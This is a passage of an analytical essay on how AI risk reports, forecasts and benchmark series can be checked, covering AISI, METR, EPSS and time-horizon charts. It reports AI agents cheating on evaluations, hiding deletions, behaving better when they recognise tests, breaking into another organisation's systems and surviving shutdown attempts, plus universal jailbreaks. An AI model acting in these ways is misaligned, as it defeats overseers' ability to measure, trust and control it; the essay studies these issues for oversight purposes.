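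The findings on safeguards were more encouraging. AISI's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that get past a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes to find one for one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Two models are also too few to show that the industry as a whole was improving, and AISI found that safeguards varied widely between developers.

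Because AISI used the same kinds of test on many models, it can show change over time better than METR's single report or FLI's changing panel. However, AISI didn't name the models when it compared their safeguards. A hospital buying a model could learn that some resist misuse much better than others, but not which ones.

### A scientific summary with updates

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest range of authors. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads about 100 experts, with advisers from more than 30 countries and several international organisations. The experts summarise published research and say where experts disagree, which gives governments a common starting point. They don't test models themselves or recommend particular policies.

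A yearly report soon goes out of date. The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on difficult reasoning tests. Bengio added a note about it before the report came out in January 2025.

The experts responded by publishing two shorter "Key Updates" that autumn, before the second full edition in February 2026. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. It reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make weapons. The November update covered safeguards and risk management, and reported that the number of companies with a frontier safety framework had more than doubled during 2025.

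The updates are timely, but they cover different subjects, so a reader can't compare the October and November updates to see whether risk went up. A bulletin would work better if every update briefly answered the same five questions and left special topics for an appendix.

### Could a later reader prove them wrong?

None of these four publications consists mainly of forecasts, but some of their claims are much easier to test than others.

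| | Schedule | Access | Type of claim | Could a later reader prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | One edition, with a repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 | Internal models and unpublished company information | Judgement of what agents could have done | The upper limit, yes; "plausibly", hardly |
| AI Safety Index | Three editions from December 2024 to December 2025 | Public documents and a voluntary survey | Grades for company practices | The facts behind a grade, but not the grade |
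| Frontier AI Trends Report | First edition in December 2025 | Models, some before release | Test results and trends | Yes, if somebody can repeat the tests |
| International AI Safety Report | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | Mostly published research | Summary of evidence and disagreement | Specific facts, but few of the overall judgements |

FLI wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Finding a policy published by another company in the index would have disproved this claim, but a grade such as C+ can't be disproved that way, because two experts may agree on every fact and still give different grades.

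AISI's eight-month doubling time is the easiest trend to test, since AISI can check it against the next generation of models. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the same tasks, and publishing the tasks might let developers train on them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are currently too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator has been too friendly to a company. Publishing evidence would help with claims that no future event can settle. Disclosure can be partial, though, as when METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face break-in but not its prompts or code.

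Discovering a rogue deployment from February or March 2026 that had survived a determined effort to shut it down would refute the upper limit in the Frontier Risk Report. METR's claim that a small rogue deployment was "plausible" is much harder to refute. Finding one would support the claim, but never finding one wouldn't disprove it, because METR didn't say that one existed.

METR's expectation that the danger would grow within months is closer to a forecast. The Hugging Face break-in in July seems to support it, although OpenAI's staff had started the agents involved. It is therefore debatable whether the agents were running without permission or had permission to run but did something forbidden. METR could have avoided this argument by publishing a probability in May, along with a rule for deciding which incidents would count.

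## Can forecasts of AI harm be checked against events?

If METR had published a probability in May, readers could have scored it by now. But they can't learn much about a forecaster from one score, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Readers need a long run of forecasts to check whether events a publisher gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, and for rare harms that could take decades.

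### How long would it take?

Suppose a quarterly bulletin forecasts one rare, serious event per issue and always gives it a 2% chance, when the true chance is 6%. An insurer that set premiums by the bulletin would collect only a third of what it needed to cover its losses.

To catch the error, the insurer can count events and object once there are too many to blame on luck. By the usual standards, a test should wrongly reject a correct 2% at most 5% of the time, and should catch a true 6% at least 80% of the time. If the forecasts are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k events in n forecasts:

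P(k events) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the true chance of the event, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n forecasts come true. The smallest n that meets both standards is 131, if the insurer objects at six or more events. That many events would occur 4.9% of the time if p is 2% and 80.4% of the time if p is 6%.

Making 131 forecasts at four a year would take almost 33 years. If a bulletin started in January 2027, readers would have to wait until the autumn of 2059 for the answer, long after people had stopped using the models in the first issue.

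The insurer learns something sooner. The chance of seeing no events in five years, or 20 issues, is 67% if the true chance per issue is 2%, and 29% if it is 6%. An insurer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be about 70% confident in the 2% rate after five years without an event. That is some help, but few insurers would want to price a large policy on it.

### More questions and commoner events

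The publisher could ask more questions. With 20 in each issue about events with a 2% chance, it would reach 131 forecasts by the seventh issue, in less than two years.

This only works if the events are independent, and AI harms often won't be. One faulty model may sit inside hundreds of products, so a bad quarter for hospitals could also be a bad quarter for banks. Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

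Effective forecasts = actual forecasts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of questions per issue and r is the correlation between any two of them. With 20 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. Each issue is worth about seven independent forecasts instead of 20, and the wait grows to 19 issues, or nearly five years. Pooling questions can also hide errors that cancel out, so a publisher who overstates the risk of fraud and understates the risk of break-ins may look perfectly calibrated on average.

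Another approach is to forecast more common events that tend to come before the serious ones. The same threefold error takes only ten forecasts to detect when the stated probability is 20% and the true one is 60%. For a hospital, the serious event might be an AI agent's medication error that injures a patient, and the more common event might be a wrong dose that the pharmacist catches. The hospital could have plenty of those catches in a quarter.

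The hospital then has to know how many caught errors there are for each injury, and that ratio can change. If pharmacists get better at spotting mistakes, caught errors go up while injuries go down. Staff also have to record the near misses. Near misses for the worst AI risks are not well documented, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts.

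### Breaking a harm into steps

Some AI harms have never happened, so forecasts of them can't yet be checked by counting events. Engineers had the same difficulty with nuclear meltdowns. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities into an overall estimate. AI risk modellers now do something similar with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

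Suppose a hypothetical cyberattack does serious damage only if four things happen: a criminal gets an AI model to help, the model writes working malware, the malware gets past the victim's defences, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 30% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

They probably aren't independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume they are, although a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. Suppose next year's models have an even chance of turning out strong or weak at this sort of work:

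| | Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Steps independent | 30% | 0.8% |
| Models turn out strong | 50% | 6.25% |
| Models turn out weak | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average of strong and weak | 30% | 3.1% |

The average chance of each step is still 30%, but the attack is nearly four times as likely. Forecasters could estimate how the steps depend on each other, but the work grows quickly, since five quantities have ten pairs to consider and ten quantities have 45. Jackson and colleagues consider this a good reason to keep risk models small.

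The estimate for each step is also uncertain. Benchmarks can show that a model is able to write malware, but not how often criminals will ask it to. Incident records tend to leave out AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Once most attackers use AI, it will also be harder to tell how well they would have done without it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on expert judgement, but Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to give a meaningful estimate.

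Most of these models also describe a single moment and assume that defenders never adapt. They cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, so several workshop participants regarded the totals as lower bounds. A lower bound is useful to a regulator choosing what to work on first, but much less useful for declaring an AI model safe.

Still, researchers can test some steps separately. In an "uplift study", they give novice hackers a challenge with and without an AI model and measure the difference. The result can confirm or correct the estimate for the second step of the invented attack, but the other three estimates remain guesses. Correcting even one estimate helps because the errors multiply. If all four are 50% too high, the final answer is about five times the true value.

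Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage from AI-assisted hacking but both predict that faster patching would prevent more of it than better passwords would. A company choosing between the two precautions could act on that prediction, but the insurer couldn't, because it needs the damage figure.

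Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing its forecasts with real outcomes, but the models exist to help people avoid those outcomes.

### How good are AI forecasters so far?

Forecasts about what AI can do have a much longer record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as were the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

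Some forecasts greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

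Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were fairly close, but the one for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. That is slightly worrying for a risk bulletin, since hacking was the ability most closely tied to harm among those forecast.

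Todd's list probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because the failures on it are correlated in the same way as the 20 questions in one bulletin. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 many people, including Todd, expected it to slow partway back towards the old pace. That one wrong guess about the trend made their forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue all wrong.

Credentials don't give a publisher an obvious way to choose its forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the overall result doesn't contradict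 Todd's finding that experts were ahead on AI.

AI systems are now capable forecasters themselves. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time, so this was effectively a tie. Choosing the bots carefully made a large difference, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

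A second comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported much the same result on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because the professionals were still competing in 2026.

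Cheap, competent forecasting bots would make it much easier to ask 20 or even 200 questions in each issue of the bulletin. But Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, because the bots would be built from the same kind of system they were judging. If the bots and that system shared a blind spot, it wouldn't show up in the bulletin until something went wrong.

### Does this skill carry over to harm?

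Some forecasting skill should carry over to AI harm, because habits such as starting from past frequencies and changing one's mind in small steps are useful on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, where a risk bulletin would need to be most reliable.

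Harm is probably harder to forecast than benchmark scores. A benchmark score depends mostly on how good the best model is, and the best models have been improving fairly steadily. Harm also depends on what people use the models for, how well they check the models' work, and whether criminals are interested. In Todd's results, most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were still right that it wouldn't have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. If they had corrected for their caution by raising every estimate, their economic forecasts would have been less accurate.

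Forecasters also learn from being wrong, and with the usual questions they find out quickly. Metaculus gives two typical examples from its spring 2026 contest: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. Tesla publishes its deliveries and a regulator publishes the filings, but nobody publishes a count of how often AI agents delete things they shouldn't and don't report it.

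Few public forecasts name a harm. One good example, from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, the numbers a thief would need to run it. The annual report grades its old predictions in public, which is rare and admirable. By its own count, it had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. But a hit rate of 48% can't show calibration unless each prediction came with a probability, because that rate would be very good for events with a 10% chance and poor for events with a 90% chance. The 13 partial hits also suggest that the wording often left room for argument.

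### A daily forecast for software flaws

Computer security already has a public forecast of harmful events, with enough outcomes to check it against. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily how likely attackers are to exploit a particular software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free.

EPSS gets round the rare-event problem by making a very large number of forecasts. The version released on 15 June 2026 scores more than 318,000 published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. *Probability and Prediction*, also from Empirical Security, whose staff helped create EPSS, explains how to check such forecasts. Because one attack on a flaw with a low score proves nothing, a checker groups all the flaws with a score near 10% and sees whether attackers exploited about a tenth of them,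 then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on.

Companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, because attackers exploit few of them. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* studied an older version of EPSS and found that attackers had exploited only about 6% of all published flaws. A company that fixed every flaw with a score of at least 10% would have fixed 80% of the exploited ones, and half of its repairs would have been to flaws that attackers exploited. A company using the scores could fix as many exploited flaws as one following the common rule of fixing everything above a certain severity, with a sixth of the work.

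Cyentia did this study with FIRST, so an outside test is stronger evidence. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They used each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication, so that neither system benefited from hindsight, and picked the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by severity. They then checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

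| Flaws published | Later listed | Caught by EPSS | Caught by severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

EPSS clearly did better than the severity list in 2025. Many flaws had the same severity score, so the severity list depended partly on how the researchers broke ties, but even the most favorable tie-break would have caught only nine. Early 2026 is too close to call, since the severity list could have caught anywhere from one to five depending on the tie-break. That quarter had 15,141 flaws to choose from but only 11 events to judge by. More than half of the listed flaws in each period were on neither list.

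In Cyentia's study, half of the flaws EPSS flagged were exploited, but in Martinuz and Ceravolo's outside test, fewer than one in 100 reached the catalogue. Much of the gap arises because Cyentia checked the forecasts against records of attacks, while Martinuz and Ceravolo used the catalogue, which is a short official list. They also tested a later version of EPSS, on new flaws that weren't already in the catalogue.

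One flaw in their data shows how much the choice of settlement source can matter. Its EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% on 18 January 2026. That last forecast covered the period up to 17 February. The government added the flaw to its catalogue on 11 March, but the catalogue doesn't record when attacks began. Judged by the listing date, the forecast missed and its Brier score is 0.41. If attacks had started before 17 February, the score would be 0.13, which is much better.

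*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the data or code behind EPSS, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out why a forecast was wrong. They can still check whether it was wrong, because FIRST lets anyone download the scores for any past day. An AI publisher could reasonably keep some of its methods private if it also made its past forecasts available.

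A bulletin could also copy EPSS's choice of question. It could forecast whether criminals will use each publicly known way to bypass a model's safeguards in the next 30 days, rather than make one forecast about whether AI will cause a disaster. Like EPSS, it would leave out how much damage an attack would do. Users would have to estimate their own losses, which a bank probably knows better than a publisher does. Some users will want a simpler answer. The security specialist Xavier Mertens wrote a script that labels EPSS scores of at least 90% "critical", at least 50% "high" and at least 10% "medium". These labels are convenient, but they apply the same thresholds to everyone, however much they stand to lose.

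### Rewriting METR's forecast

METR wrote in May 2026 that it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in seems to support METR's forecast, but it may not be enough to confirm it.

But nobody can score the May statement, because it predicted how plausible something would become rather than an event by a given date. It set no end date for "within months" and no number for "substantially". People can also argue over whether the break-in counts as a rogue deployment, since OpenAI's staff had started the agents. If nothing had happened over the summer, METR could still have said that the danger had grown and the world had been lucky.

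A bulletin published on the same day could have contained this entry instead. The 10% is invented, since METR gave no probability.

| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI agents run by a frontier developer enter another organisation's computers without its permission |
| Window | 1 June to 31 August 2026 |
| Probability | 10% |
| Settlement source | A public statement by the developer, or a published investigation by outsiders with access to the agents' records, by 30 September 2026 |
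| If neither source confirms it | The event counts as not having happened |

The Hugging Face break-in settles this one as "yes". The entry's Brier score would be (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. With a quiet summer, it would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Other forecasters could have answered the same question:

| Stated probability | Score if it happened | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
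| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who said 40% gets the better score this time, but 40% may not have been the right number, because a perfectly calibrated forecast of 10% will score 0.81 one time in ten. Still, somebody can add the result to a record, which isn't possible with the original statement.

The wording of the event matters as much as the probability. If the entry had covered only agents that no employee had started, which is closer to what METR meant by a rogue deployment, the break-in wouldn't have counted. Unless something else did, the same 10% would have scored 0.01 instead of 0.81. Anyone writing the entry in December already knows what happened in July and will naturally choose words that fit it, so the publisher has to settle the wording before the forecast window opens.

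The last row of the entry treats silence as "no", which lets the publisher close the question on time. But if a developer hides a break-in, that improves the score of everyone who gave a break-in a low probability. Requiring developers to report such events would make this settlement source much more reliable.

### When a warning works

If developers had read that entry in May and cut their test agents off from the internet, they might have prevented incidents that summer. The forecast would then have looked too high because developers had acted on it. After a few years of this, readers might conclude that the publisher exaggerates.

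In some cases no published forecast can be accurate, because developers react to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a break-in is 30% if developers do nothing and 5% if they take precautions, and that they take precautions only when the published figure is 10% or more. If the publisher forecasts 10% or more, developers act and the true chance is 5%. If it forecasts less than 10%, they do nothing and the true chance is 30%.

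The forecast could still be calibrated if developers reacted less strongly. For example, if each percentage point in the published figure led them to reduce the true chance by one point, publishing 15% would lower the true chance from 30% to 15%. But the publisher would have to know in advance how developers react, and it probably won't.

It would be more practical to publish two forecasts: a 30% chance of a break-in if developers leave their test agents online, and a 5% chance if they disconnect them by 1 July. Developers can then see how much the precaution lowers the risk, which a single forecast wouldn't show. After the forecast period ends, the publisher scores only the forecast whose condition was met. The publisher therefore needs a second source to establish whether developers disconnected the agents, and has fewer outcomes for checking each forecast.

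The publisher could also forecast something that the precaution doesn't prevent. Evacuating a city doesn't stop the hurricane, so meteorologists can still check the forecast after everyone has left. Agents that can't reach the internet may still try to, and a developer could count the blocked attempts. If the publisher predicted at least 50 attempts and the developer counted 70, the forecast was correct even though nobody got hurt.

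To claim credit for a quarter when the predicted harm didn't occur, a publisher should have named the precaution beforehand and be able to show that somebody took it. Otherwise, it could explain away every false alarm by saying that its warning must have worked.

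## Can scores stay comparable as models and tests change?

A publisher needs years of issues to build a track record, but AI tests don't stay useful that long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The publisher then has to change the test, and the new figures aren't comparable with the old ones, which statisticians call a break in series. The CDC had the same problem when it widened its definition of flu-like illness.

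### Four ways a series breaks

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz reports. No later model can score higher, so flat scores from now on wouldn't show that progress had stopped.

The same result illustrates a second kind of break, a changed setup. A test's setup includes the instructions, tools and software that the tester puts around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and only 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, almost nine points higher, but comparing that 79% with the 100% would put OpenAI's model well ahead. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapted one is probably a better guide to what a determined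 user could get out of GPT-6.2 Astra, which matters more for judging danger.

Scores also stop being comparable when a test's tasks change. In January 2026, METR changed the tasks behind its best-known chart, and GPT-5's result rose by 55% even though the model had not changed.

Finally, models can learn the test or recognise that they are being tested. A developer may train a model on similar questions, as Singh and colleagues showed with data from Arena. An agent may also find a way to pass without doing the task as intended. METR's update for March to June 2026 reported that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. If METR's reviewers hadn't caught those runs, an increase in cheating would have been mistaken for an increase in ability.

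If a model can recognise tests, its safety score can improve without its behaviour in real use improving. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test (all the figures are invented). If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 1%. The bulletin would show an 80% improvement, but the agent would behave just as badly on real tasks. The publisher could only discover this by checking the test results against records of ordinary use.

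### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's chart is a good case to study because METR has published most of what it changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

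METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates for some tasks. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

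Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. In an invented example, h is two hours and b is 1. The agent then has a 20% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

Results vary a lot among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

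### How the figures moved

In January 2026, METR (2026) went from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models on the old chart, including these:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
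| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

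Mixing old and new figures would be worse than using either set alone. Someone who took o3's horizon from the old chart and GPT-5's from the new one would see a 2.3-fold increase, but the increase was 1.5-fold on the old tasks and 1.8-fold on the new ones.

METR had also switched testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small part of the changes, and that most came from the new tasks and from chance.

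In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model. The fix lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate this correction.

Saturation was harder to fix. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded on so many tasks that METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

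### The November 2026 update

For METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, so METR is less sure how long the tasks take people.

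A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2024. The difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the tasks have changed. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. Four months is close to METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023.

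The judgement tasks don't fit on the chart because nobody can convert their results into hours. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR's ratings still rose, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

The doubling time is at least more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because it depends on the ratio between horizons, which stays the same if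 every horizon is too long by the same factor.

An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out like this. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts for the harder tasks. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

Even a reliable doubling time doesn't mean that AI improves by equal steps. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A risk bulletin can avoid some of this problem by counting events,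 since 20 unauthorised payments are always twice as many as ten.

### How to join two series

Before replacing a test, a publisher should run the old and new versions on the same models. The publisher can then use the results to work out how the two scales relate and convert the old scores to the new scale.

Suppose a bulletin reports unauthorised actions per 1,000 test tasks, and the publisher introduces harder tasks in the third quarter.

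| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 10 | 12 | 15 | – |
| New test | – | – | 30 | 33 |
| Joined by doubling the old figures | 20 | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| Joined by adding 15 to the old figures | 25 | 27 | 30 | 33 |

If both tests had not been run in Q3, readers would see the score jump from 15 to 33 and think the problem had more than doubled. The new test shows a rise of only 10% between Q3 and Q4.

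The overlap is consistent with two ways of adjusting the earlier quarters. If the new tasks double the chance of an unauthorised action, the publisher should double the old figures, and the rate has risen by 65% since Q1. If they add a fixed number of failures, the publisher should add 15 to each old figure, and the rise is 32%. A second quarter of overlap would help to decide between them. For example, if the new test had also been run in Q2, a result of 24 would favour doubling and a result of 27 would favour adding.

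METR's January figures show that multiplying all old scores by the same number can fail to make them comparable with new ones. GPT-5's horizon was 1.55 times as long on the new tasks, but the later GPT-4's was only 0.42 times as long. METR did better by retesting old models. It couldn't retest all of them, partly because developers had withdrawn some, and it kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the change, but both calculations include those three old figures. A bulletin's publisher should get developers to keep a few old models available for retesting.

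The publisher should also keep the original figures available. METR still shows its old chart next to the newer one, shares its data and code, and keeps a dated list of changes. Concordia AI could do the same for the two versions of its platform.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI takes this idea further with its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index combines 41 benchmarks, and links them through models that have taken more than one. It uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the researchers put models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simple form, the rule is:

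Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, and a is 1 for both (the scores are invented).

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
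| Model X | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model Y | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Model Z | – | 60% | 4.0 |

The old benchmark puts Y 2.2 units above X, and the new one puts Z 1.8 units above Y. Z is therefore 4.0 units above X, even though X and Z have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Z would score 98% on the old benchmark.

The comparison between X and Z depends on Y. If Y had seen the old benchmark's answers in training, its 90% would be too high, and so would Z's lead over X. The link is more reliable when more models have taken both benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes about the organisation, describes an internal version of the index that Anthropic built, mostly with its own private benchmarks. Few results link the private and public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

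Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a version of GPT-5 150. Epoch planned to keep those two scores fixed as it added benchmarks, but each new benchmark can still change any other model's score.

The index also assumes that one general ability explains most of the scores. This assumption works fairly well for tracking overall progress but poorly for a risk bulletin, because a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and average at most other things would get an average score.

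### The same scale in different hands

A series can also become inconsistent if different people apply the same method differently. Avalanche forecasters in the Alps have shared a five-level danger scale since 1993, from "low" to "very high". Techel, Mitterer and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts*, checked whether 23 forecast centres used it in the same way. They compared the levels given to neighbouring regions on the same day, over 477 days in four winters. They couldn't easily check whether the forecasts were right, because a slope can be dangerous without an avalanche happening.

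Neighbouring regions typically had the same level on 91% of days when one centre forecast for both, but on only 63% when different centres did. The gap remained when Techel and colleagues compared only regions of similar size and height. Since forecasters chose level 2 or 3 about 80% of the time, regions would agree by chance on about 40% of days.

Real differences in snow could explain some of this, because many borders follow mountain ridges that also divide the weather. But three centres that forecast for partly the same mountains in Lombardy, in northern Italy, also agreed on only 63% of days.

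Techel and colleagues also measured whether one region tended to get higher levels than its neighbour:

Bias ratio = (days the same + days higher) ÷ (days the same + days lower)

If two regions agree on 60 days out of 100, and the first is higher on 30 and lower on 10, the ratio is (60 + 30) ÷ (60 + 10), or 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean that each region is higher equally often. Several centres had ratios clearly above or below 1 when compared with their neighbours. In one area on the Swiss border, the Lombardy forecasters used the top two levels on 5.2% of days, and the Swiss forecasters used them on fewer than 1.2%.

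One cause was that the scale didn't specify whether a region with mixed conditions should get its highest level or its most widespread one, so centres with large regions tended to publish higher levels. A skier used to French forecasts might therefore take a Swiss "3" too lightly.

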